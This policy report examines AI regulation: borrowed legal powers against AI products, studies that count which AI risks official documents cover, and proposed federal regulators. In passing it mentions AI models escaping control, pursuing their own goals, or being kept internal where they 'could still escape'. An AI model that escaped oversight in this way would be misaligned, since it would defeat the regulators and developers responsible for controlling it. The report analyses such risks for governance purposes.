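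On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a much bolder reading. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a company might deceive consumers if it deliberately steers its model's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state AI law. For example, if a state requires a hiring program's maker to correct for bias against older applicants, the correction itself could be deceptive, on the view that employers expect the most accurate score possible. Holland & Knight (2026) traces this reasoning to the way AI companies market their products as giving the best output they can. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) and Fight for the Future, two digital rights groups that support action against real deception, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, which they regard as the government dictating what private speakers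 may say. The same few words in the statute have thus supported a case against an AI tool, the reversal of that case, and a plan to weaken state regulation of AI.

### Speed and its price

The table sets the harm that worried officials in each case beside the harm they had to allege.

| Power and target | Harm feared | Harm the law covers | Remedy available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls: Anthropic | Criminals or hostile states using a model for cyberattacks | Controlled technology reaching foreigners | Licence requirement, which stopped all use |
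| Data protection: ChatGPT | False answers, children's exposure, opaque training | Using personal data without a legal basis, notice or accuracy | Ban on processing; fines |
| Data protection: Replika | Sexual remarks to minors; harm to fragile users | Using minors' data without a valid contract | Ban on processing; fines |
| Data protection: DeepSeek | Italians' data going to China | Using personal data without proper notice or safeguards | Ban on processing, hard to enforce abroad |
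| Consumer protection: Rite Aid | Biased and mistaken facial recognition | Substantial injury that shoppers can't avoid | Five-year ban; deletion of data and algorithms |
| Consumer protection: companion chatbots | Emotional dependence and self-harm among children | False claims, or substantial and unavoidable injury | Demands for information; orders if a case succeeds |
| Consumer protection: auditor pledges | Companies losing control of their models | A broken promise that misleads consumers | Order to stop the deception |

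Borrowed powers vary widely in speed. The Commerce Department acted within hours and the Garante within days, because both could impose a restriction first and defend it afterwards. The FTC usually has to investigate first, and it acted against Rite Aid years too late to help most of the people affected. The faster powers carry a higher risk of error because officials need not publish their evidence or hear the other side before the order takes effect.

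How well a borrowed law fits the risk seems to matter less for stopping a product than for improving it. An export order or a data-protection ban stops the product whatever the regulator's real worry is. The company must then satisfy the regulator before the product can return, and the law limits what the regulator can properly ask for. The Garante could require notices and age checks but not a limit on how attached users become to an AI companion. Lutnick asked for safeguards that export law doesn't mention, which gave him more freedom but made his demands harder to justify in public.

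Officials can also apply a borrowed power selectively, as they did most plainly with Anthropic. In February 2026 the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never before given an American company. After this, even a well-founded order in June was bound to look like retaliation. The R Street Institute worries that this government or a later one could now use export orders against any laboratory it finds inconvenient.

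The courts have not settled how far the government may go. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the Pentagon's designation and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case.

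## Which AI risks official documents cover: the measurements

The older laws that officials apply to AI often don't mention it, so a count of official documents about AI will miss many of the powers that governments use. Researchers have still made such counts because they are the broadest evidence available of which AI risks governments have written about.

Hung and colleagues, from the research group MIT FutureTech and its partners, published the most detailed count of American federal documents in September 2026. They scored 684 documents for their coverage of 24 AI risks and 14 economic sectors, then compared the results with 272 experts' judgments of how vulnerable each sector is.

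### How a language model scored the documents

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of laws, bills, orders and standards that directly address AI, maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By design, it leaves out laws of general application, such as securities regulation, civil rights law and tort, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. The researchers selected federal documents whose last major step, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The set therefore includes bills that never passed, and it ends before the export order to Anthropic.

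A "document" can be a single section of a law. One such section, from a flood-forecasting law, concerns a research fellowship and lists AI as a possible research priority. It counts as much as a major executive order.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each document 1, 2 or 3 for every risk and every sector. A 1 means no mention. A 2 means a mention of no more than a few sentences, without specific measures. A 3 means explicit measures, typically at least a paragraph on a risk or several sentences on a sector. A risk's breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention it, and its depth is the share of those mentions that score a 3.

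This adds up to about 26,000 scores, and the model's reliability has had only a small test. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports a comparison of five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the scoring, warns that the model tends to find coverage wherever a document contains the language of governance, and that the scores show broad patterns only. An earlier version of the initiative's *AI Governance Map* also warned that the model had misapplied the category "governance failure", making its high count unreliable. To prevent this mistake, the September study doesn't count a description of a government committee unless the document also describes how oversight might fail. The category still ranks second of the 24, so its count may still be unreliable.

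### What the documents cover

The table gives the four most common risks and a selection of the others.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 |
| AI that performs unreliably | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Races between developers or states | 251 | 37% | 41 |
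| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 |
| Devaluation of human work | 16 | 2% | 0 |
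| Risks from interacting agents | 9 | 1% | 1 |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0% | 0 |

For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it set out detailed measures. The depth figures at the bottom of the table mean little because the counts are so small. One more detailed document on interacting agents, for example, would double the total for that risk.

National security is the most covered sector, with 415 documents, followed by public administration and scientific research with 392 each. Health care appears in 170 and finance in 93. National security also gets the most detail, with specific measures in 282 of its documents, compared with 36 for finance.

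The high count for national security is partly a result of how Congress passes laws. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* looked at 147 documents in the archive that came from laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from the acts that authorise defence spending. Congress passes one of these every year, even when other bills stall, so members have a good reason to attach their AI proposals to it.

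### The expert survey

The vulnerability ratings come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

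The experts scored how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The researchers declared a consensus when at least 90% of the answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Finance had a median rating of 5 on 17 of the 24 risks.

Participants also estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. On average, they gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave weapons and cyberattacks 21% and concentration of power 18%. Concentration of power appears in 21 of the federal documents, only one of which sets out detailed measures.

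These probabilities are probably too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. Some participants had also volunteered, and the most worried specialists may have been more likely to do so. The definition of catastrophe is also uneven, since a $100 billion loss is much easier to imagine than a million deaths.

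The sector ratings may also partly reflect existing regulation. One participant explained the high rating for finance partly by its "regulatory exposure from AI system failures", which would make a sector look more vulnerable because regulators already watch it. The ratings for AI welfare mean little because the survey defined harm only in terms of people and institutions. Commonwealth Bank, an Australian bank, paid for the survey and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

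### The divergence score

To compare the ratings with the documents, Hung and colleagues calculated a gap for every pair of a risk and a sector:

normalised vulnerability = (median rating − 1) ÷ 4

sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector ÷ documents that mention the risk

gap = normalised vulnerability − sector share

The median rating for fraud and finance is 5, which rescales to (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1.0. Of the 160 documents that mention fraud, about 32 (20%) also mention finance, so the sector share is 0.2. The gap is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

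The study's appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks. The example is still valid if this is only a printing error, but if the model used the swapped definitions, the documents counted under fraud are really about cyberattacks and weapons.

Most gaps are positive because of how they are calculated. Experts rated most sectors at least moderately vulnerable to most risks, and a rating of 3 is converted to 0.5. A sector with that rating has a positive gap unless at least half of the documents on the risk mention it. If all 14 sectors had a rating of 3, the average document would have to mention seven of them to close every gap, but the 684 documents mention about four on average. For a sector rated 5, the gap closes only if every document on the risk mentions it. A law against faked election videos would widen the gap for finance if it didn't discuss banks. The size of a gap therefore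 doesn't measure how much regulation is missing, and the researchers use the scores only to rank sectors.

The researchers combine each sector's 24 gaps into one figure by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps, so gaps of 0.8 and 0 combine to 0.57, while two gaps of 0.4 combine to 0.4. It also removes the sign, so a sector with far more attention than its rating implies would score as badly as one with far too little. Finance has the largest gap on this measure, even when the researchers leave out AI welfare, which no document mentions.

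Their other score also accounts for detail. It replaces the sector share with the geometric mean of that share and an adjusted depth figure, which runs from 0.1, if none of the documents that mention a given risk and sector set out detailed measures, to 1, if all of them do. If the sector share for fraud in finance were 0.2 and half of the documents that mention both set out detailed measures, the adjusted depth would be 0.55, the coverage value would be √(0.2 × 0.55) = 0.33, and the gap would be 0.67. Finance and health care have the largest gaps on this score. The gaps for national security and information are wider than on sector share alone, because many documents mention these sectors together with a risk but give little detail about it.

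### Whether the thinly covered risks lack an agency

If risks got little coverage because no agency was responsible for them, the least-covered risks in the table would be those without an agency. Interacting agents and AI that pursues its own goals fit this explanation. The AI testing centre within NIST can test models for such behaviour, but no federal body regulates it.

Several other risks fall partly within an agency's authority but get few detailed measures. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates pollution from the power stations that supply data centres, the Department of Labor enforces employment standards, and the FTC and the Justice Department enforce competition law. Yet at most ten of the 684 documents set out detailed measures on environmental harm, inequality and jobs, or concentration of power. Conversely, no agency has the job of slowing a race between AI developers,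 but 251 documents mention such a race. Matching risks to agencies this way is rough, since the agencies' authority covers only part of each risk. Still, whether an agency exists predicts the counts poorly.

Finance is the clearest case of a sector with thin coverage for a different reason. Bank regulators mostly rely on older laws that already cover banks' use of AI, so they have less need for new AI documents, and AGORA excludes those older laws. A low count can therefore mean either that nobody regulates a sector's use of AI or that existing laws already do. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this for finance and health care, but argue that AI may cause problems there, such as opaque decisions, that the general rules don't fully address.

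Politics explains some of the pattern better than mandates do. Hung and colleagues suggest that legislators find it hard to agree on risks such as inequality and concentration of power because these raise questions about who should gain and lose. Members of both parties can support protecting AI systems from hackers. Concern about China probably explains much of the attention to races to develop AI.

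Timing also affects coverage. Multi-agent systems were new during most of the study's six years, and NIST's initiative on agent standards began in February 2026, just after the study's cut-off. Some sectors use little AI so far. Hotels, restaurants and other personal services together appear in only 33 documents.

A separate study shows how much the results depend on the choice of documents. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Covi Franklin, 2026) scored 21 prominent laws, frameworks, declarations and company policies against 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions backed by enforcement. The average was 0.64. Risks of losing control of AI scored highest, at 1.04, whereas a related risk in the federal study, AI pursuing its own goals, is near the bottom. Franklin chose documents for their relevance to frontier AI and included the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and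 Google DeepMind, which deal mainly with such risks. Economic risks scored lowest, at 0.30, and the federal study also finds them neglected.

Franklin argues that governance documents cover the risks their writers already have tools for. A laboratory knows how to test its own models, so its policy covers dangerous capabilities. Addressing job losses would need coordinated work by labour ministries, schools and welfare systems, and no company is likely to write binding rules against its own market power. This explanation is broader than one based on mandates, because it also applies to companies, which have no mandate. However, the scores are one person's judgement, and which risks score highest depends largely on the choice of documents.

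### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that govern AI models built elsewhere, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. The researchers looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. A language model helped find and classify most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each against the original text. The count stops at 30 July 2026 and excludes defence and national security, the sector that dominates the American documents.

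The 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills identified contain 382 provisions. About a quarter of the documents (25) and of the provisions (97) are sector-specific. Finance has the most sector-specific provisions with 21, followed by digital services with 17 and criminal law with 12. All 97 come from ten of the 20 jurisdictions.

The finance provisions all appear in guidance, yet Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of the 21 as enforceable. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection. Finance ranks first in this study and near the bottom of the American count, partly because the studies count different things. This is another reason to doubt that the thin American coverage means banks are unsupervised.

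Sector rules apply only to firms that a sector regulator already supervises. Of the 97 sector provisions, 25 apply to AI providers. Only four require anyone to evaluate the model itself, and none of those four is enforceable.

No sector document in the study deals with the environment. Seven provisions, in Taiwan, India, Kenya, the United Kingdom and Brazil, include environmental harm in general lists of AI risks, but no jurisdiction had passed an environmental duty specific to AI. Schwab and colleagues warn against reading much into this gap. Their search left out rules on carbon disclosure and on the strain that data centres put on electricity grids, and ordinary environmental law may apply to both. The same caution applies to the American figure of 38 documents.

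The evidence on prohibitions supports the idea that existing law shapes what governments regulate. The 127 prohibitions are most common in areas where they could be added to existing criminal or online safety law, such as manipulation and the protection of children. Only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though the excluded national security rules may also cover such weapons. But legislators may have written criminal laws about children first because almost everyone agrees on them, in which case that agreement explains both the old laws and the new bans.

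### Enforcement and incidents

Official documents are a weak guide to what happens to companies. Britain has 44 provisions in the middle-power study, more than any other country except Australia. Twelve are binding, but none of those imposes a duty on a model's developer. Japan has no binding law in the study, but an expert the researchers interviewed there said that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order.

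Franklin scored 168 pairings of a document with a broad category of risk, and only 2% combined specific provisions with a way to enforce them, almost all in the EU AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms. Schwab and colleagues studied 144 public bodies, 31 of which were set up specifically for AI. Only four of those 31 have enforcement powers, and one of the four exists only in a Kenyan bill.

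American enforcement gives a rough check on the document counts. Few of the documents cover finance, yet the OCC has repeatedly required banks to correct AI-related problems. This suggests that older mandates matter more than the counts indicate. No published study appears to have tested this properly by classifying enforcement cases by risk and comparing them with the document counts and the agencies' legal powers.

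Incident data would help separate neglected risks from rare ones. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on news reports, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. But such records are more likely to include harms that are sudden and have an identifiable victim. Official reports are similarly biased, because companies report what some regulator requires. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Others, such as South Korea, use channels built for financial or computer failures, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, outage or suspicious payment may never be reported.

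The same bias affects harms that arise from many systems at once. Every reporting duty Schwab and colleagues found requires one organisation to report on its own model, service or deployment, and no body has the job of combining the reports. If thousands of separate agents took a group of online shops offline, each operator could truthfully report that its own agent had done nothing unusual. A low incident count for interacting agents would then result from the lack of a regulator, so it would not be evidence that the risk is small.

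## Proposals for closing the gaps

To close a gap in the law, legislators have to choose a body to deal with the harm and define what that body covers. Each new definition will leave out some products, as "device" left out wellness chatbots and "plant pest" left out engineered grass. In the 1970s Congress tried to get around this with two laws, one on workplaces and one on chemicals, that were supposed to cover whatever other agencies had missed.

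### Laws that cover what other agencies leave

Before 1976, federal laws covered drugs, pesticides and pollution, but no agency had a general power to restrict an industrial chemical. The Toxic Substances Control Act gave the EPA that power. To avoid overlap, Congress excluded drugs, pesticides and other products that had their own laws. It also excluded tobacco, although no agency then regulated cigarettes as a product, and that gap remained for 33 years.

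The Act has a procedure for risks that overlap with another agency's work. If the EPA finds that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk and thinks another agency's law could deal with it, the EPA sends that agency a report and gives it at least 90 days to respond. The EPA cannot act if the other agency declares that there is no such risk or starts its own action. If the other agency did nothing, the original law let the EPA choose whether to act, but Congress made action mandatory in 2016.

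The EPA has made few referrals, and some led to long delays. In 1985 it referred butadiene, a cancer-causing chemical used to make synthetic rubber, to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. OSHA tightened the exposure limit for butadiene 11 years later. In 1986 the EPA referred a group of solvents called glycol ethers. OSHA proposed limits in 1993 but dropped the proposal in 2003, by which time companies had largely stopped using the solvents.

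OSHA's 1970 statute deals with overlap differently. It requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, even if no specific rule covers the hazard. But it does not apply to working conditions over which another federal agency "exercises" authority. The Supreme Court interpreted that verb in *Chao v. Mallard Bay Drilling* (2002), after an explosion on a drilling barge in Louisiana killed four workers. The company argued that OSHA could not penalise it because the Coast Guard was responsible for the barge. The Court ruled unanimously for OSHA because the Coast Guard had authority to regulate the hazard but had not used it.

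This rule deals well with agencies that wait for one another, since an agency that does nothing no longer keeps others out. It works less well if an agency claims a subject and then does little about it. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) claimed responsibility for aircraft crews' working conditions. OSHA mostly stayed out of aircraft cabins until 2013, when the FAA agreed that some OSHA rules, such as those on noise, could apply there.

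An AI law on this model would require companies to prevent serious hazards from their systems and would not need to list risky uses. A named agency would enforce the duty unless another agency already did. The agency would still have to prove that a hazard was serious and recognised, which is difficult for new harms. If the law copied OSHA's wording, it would cover a chatbot that encouraged a suicide but probably not one that made its users lonely.

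### One merged agency

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the usual model for people who want to put scattered duties in one agency. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed it in 2007, arguing that the government protected people who bought toasters better than people who took out mortgages. Congress created the bureau in 2010 and gave it the job of writing rules under 18 older consumer laws. It supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, along with mortgage companies and payday lenders of any size.

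The merger solved a problem with the bank regulators' priorities. They had cared most about whether banks were profitable and stable, and a harmful loan could be profitable. But the bureau's jurisdiction still depended on lobbying. Congress exempted most car dealers, so the bureau can supervise a car loan from a large bank but generally not one that a dealer makes itself.

The seven agencies that gave up duties to the CFPB had all been doing roughly the same job, protecting borrowers, whereas the officials who deal with AI at the FDA, NHTSA and the OCC do different jobs that involve the same technology. Moving the FDA's software reviewers into an AI agency would separate them from colleagues who understand the scanners that produce the images the software analyzes. A merged agency would make more sense for work that depends less on knowledge of a particular field, such as testing general-purpose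 models and collecting incident reports.

A merger also puts many duties under one appointee. In February 2025, Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, told its staff to stop nearly all their work. The bureau's duties had not changed, but no other agency could fully take them over. Before the CFPB, when seven agencies shared the work, a president who wanted to stop it would have had to persuade officials at several of them.

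### An office in the Commerce Department

The main bills before Congress would each put a new AI regulator in the Department of Commerce, which already hosts the government's AI testing centre. They grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it in June 2026. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing that provision. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it would displace so many state laws.

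Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; have an outside auditor check each year that it does |
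| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Have a licensed private verifier judge whether the plan and safeguards are good enough |

A model poses a catastrophic risk under the bill if it could foreseeably contribute to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes with little human oversight, or escaping control. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft did not require a single incident. Adding that requirement excluded harms that build up through many small events.

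Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, supports the bill but finds two faults in its thresholds. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that found a more efficient way to train a dangerous model might fall outside the law. The higher levels also require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent far more than $10 billion but sold nothing would face only the lightest duties. If it used its model only internally, it would probably never have to publish a report, since that duty applies when a company deploys a model.

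The bill's emergency power has no revenue test. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic got none of these protections when the department used export controls against it in June. The July bill would also have made this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could still have used export controls by claiming a different reason, such as access by foreigners.

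In November Trahan produced a revised FRONTIER Act. Two more proposals followed: the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three, none of which was law.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
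| Who checks the models | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required before release | Yes, set by the government |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The last row shows how quickly opinion on preemption changed. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, auditing and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary cited the laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of such duties. Illinois has since become the third state to enact such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September a coalition of advocacy groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators for a federal minimum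 that states could exceed.

SAFE AI goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The department's testing centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, so if it were enacted in June 2027, companies would have until December 2028. However, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

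MONITOR is closest to the FDA's system of approval before sale. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does informally. It would replace a confidential framework with a statute, giving developers a published basis for what officials ask of them.

### A separate commission

An office in the Commerce Department answers to a secretary who also promotes American exports. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a separate body that would work only on AI. Cass Sunstein is a law professor who, under President Barack Obama, ran the White House office that reviews regulations. His commission would have five members, which he thinks would make it more deliberative than an agency with one head. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. It might have to report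 on the risks of AI within 90 days of its creation, perhaps with a classified version. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

He takes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as one of his models. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear programme from 1946, and from 1954 it also had to promote private nuclear power and regulate its safety. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving safety to the NRC and research to another agency. The law gave the NRC five commissioners with fixed terms, whom the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The nuclear industry pays most of the NRC's costs through fees.

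The main obstacle to copying this arrangement is now constitutional. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that Congress could protect members of the FTC from dismissal over policy. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Court refused to extend that protection to an agency with a single director. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without citing a cause, and the Court heard her case in December. Sunstein writes that the Court has since rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few others. He thinks it unlikely, though possible, that Congress could still create an independent AI commission.

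His alternative is a public promise by the president not to dismiss commissioners without cause, which no court could enforce. Commissioners may have little protection in practice. Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the NRC, in June 2025, before the Court had ruled on Slaughter's case. Without protection from dismissal, a five-member commission would still have some advantages over an office, such as open disagreement among its members, but a president could remove the dissenters.

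Others have wanted a dedicated AI agency for years. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate panel in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an independent licensing body that September. Their 2025 bill would instead put the Department of Energy in charge of testing and fine companies that refuse at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that this system could include a new agency.

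### A duty to find and refer gaps

The cheapest design would leave every regulator's jurisdiction unchanged but require each one to report the AI harms it hears about and has no authority to address. A central office would collect the reports and refer each harm to a body that could act, or tell legislators if none existed.

A British bill comes close to this. In 2023 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed an AI Authority that would check that regulators took account of AI, align their approaches and look for gaps between their responsibilities. The bill passed the House of Lords but lapsed at the 2024 election. Holmes reintroduced it in 2025, without government support, and it has not become law. The Labour government has promised binding rules but not yet introduced them. They would cover only the most powerful models, so they would leave out most of the gaps that the Ada Lovelace Institute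 found, such as recruitment software.

How well a referral works depends on what the receiving body must do next. American transport officials must answer NTSB recommendations within 90 days, but they can refuse them, as NHTSA did in 2020 when the NTSB asked it to make safety assessments compulsory for self-driving cars. Under British law, certain consumer groups can file a "super-complaint", and the competition authority must publish a response within 90 days. Citizens Advice, a charity, filed one in 2005 about payment protection insurance, which banks often sold to borrowers who could never claim on it. Banks eventually repaid customers about £38 billion. Other regulators and the courts secured much of that repayment using powers they already had.

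A duty to refer therefore suits harms that several agencies could address but each leaves to the others. If no agency has the power to act, a referral only makes legislators aware of the gap. That is still useful, because legislators have not been told about these gaps and can give that as a reason for not acting.

### Four cases under each design

The table applies each design to four harms. Where a design exists only in outline, the entries are based on the model it copies, assuming legislators would follow that model closely.

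| Design | Companion chatbot that fails a suicidal user | Dangerous model used only inside its developer | Outage caused by thousands of interacting agents | Biased hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling law | Covered if the hazard could cause death or serious injury | Covered only if the duty protects outsiders | No single company created the hazard | Left to the existing regulator while it acts |
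| Merged agency | Covered if the agency handles consumer complaints | Covered only with new powers over development | One agency would see all the reports | Covered, if the agency takes over employment law |
| FRONTIER | Not covered | Emergency orders; further duties for large developers | Only if one incident is catastrophic | Not covered |
| MONITOR | Probably not covered | The approval requirement starts only at release | Only if tests before release look for it | Probably not covered |
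| SAFE AI | Probably not covered | Tests before internal use | Shops might sue the developers | Applicants might sue the developer |
| Commission | Depends on how Congress defines its subject | Reports and emergency orders | Could investigate without naming a culprit first | Covered, if Congress includes discrimination |
| Duty to refer | The FDA or FTC would report it | The AI testing centre could report it, if the developer let it test the model | Each regulator would see a fragment | No gap in authority to report |

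The three bills would do little for victims of companion chatbots, however strong the bills' powers over frontier models, because their thresholds are based on catastrophe and these victims die one at a time. King regards the narrow focus as a strength, because it limits the federal law to dangers that states handle badly and leaves states free to regulate how people use AI. Users in states without a chatbot law would have to rely on the FTC and the courts.

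Only SAFE AI would require government tests of a model before the developer used it internally. If approval is required only at release, a company with a worrying model has a reason to keep it in-house, where it could still escape or help to build a more dangerous successor. The July version of FRONTIER would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and would let the commerce secretary stop that use in an emergency, though the secretary would first have to find out about the danger.

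Most of the designs do not work for the interacting agents. A one-day outage at online shops would probably cause far less than $1 billion in property damage, and the agents might run on many different models. Liability under SAFE AI looks more promising because the shops could sue over an unintended action without waiting for a regulator, though they would still have to show whose model took it. A commission with broad power to investigate could start more easily, since it could collect records from every operator before deciding whether anyone was at fault.

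Hiring software is different because the authority already exists. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the laws against discrimination at work, whatever tool an employer uses, and must investigate the complaints it receives. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate, which is how biased software usually works. A new agency under him would probably have received the same order. Applicants can still sue, and a federal judge has let older applicants pursue a group claim against Workday over its screening tools.

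### Objections to a new regulator

People who fear slow approval often cite the NRC, which issued no licence to build a new reactor between 1978 and 2012. Regulation alone does not explain that gap, because high costs and weak demand for electricity had led companies to cancel many reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. But regulators do have an incentive to delay, since the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong and rarely notices the harm a delay causes. An AI model may also be obsolete after a year in a queue. Deadlines help only if the regulator can meet them. Letting a model go on sale when officials miss the deadline would repeat the law under which thalidomide almost reached American pharmacies. The emergency power in FRONTIER avoids a queue, but officials can use it only after somebody has spotted the danger.

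Speed also depends on staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a pre-release check binds developers only as far as the testing centre has the capacity to carry it out. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, about ten times what Congress gave it for 2026. The institute thinks that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing.

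The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* takes the opposite view, arguing that nobody yet knows which tests would show that a model is safe, so the priority is to draw money and talent into measurement through licensed private verifiers. King adds that verifiers would compete for developers' business and could lose their licences for shoddy work.

That competition could also lower standards, because the developer chooses and pays its verifier. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and some of the worst bonds had the highest ratings. Countrywide chose a lenient supervisor under similar incentives. King assumes that developers would avoid an incompetent verifier, but a developer in a hurry might prefer a lenient one. The July bill tried to limit this by requiring verifiers to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the government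 within 72 hours and by having the GAO review their independence each year. But the bill gave employees no route for reporting violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out, and insiders are often the first to notice when an outside check is failing.

Companies can also influence a law before any regulator exists. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Such lobbying is a reason to be careful about who writes the definitions. It is a weaker reason to have no regulator, since companies have even more influence when every safeguard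 is voluntary.

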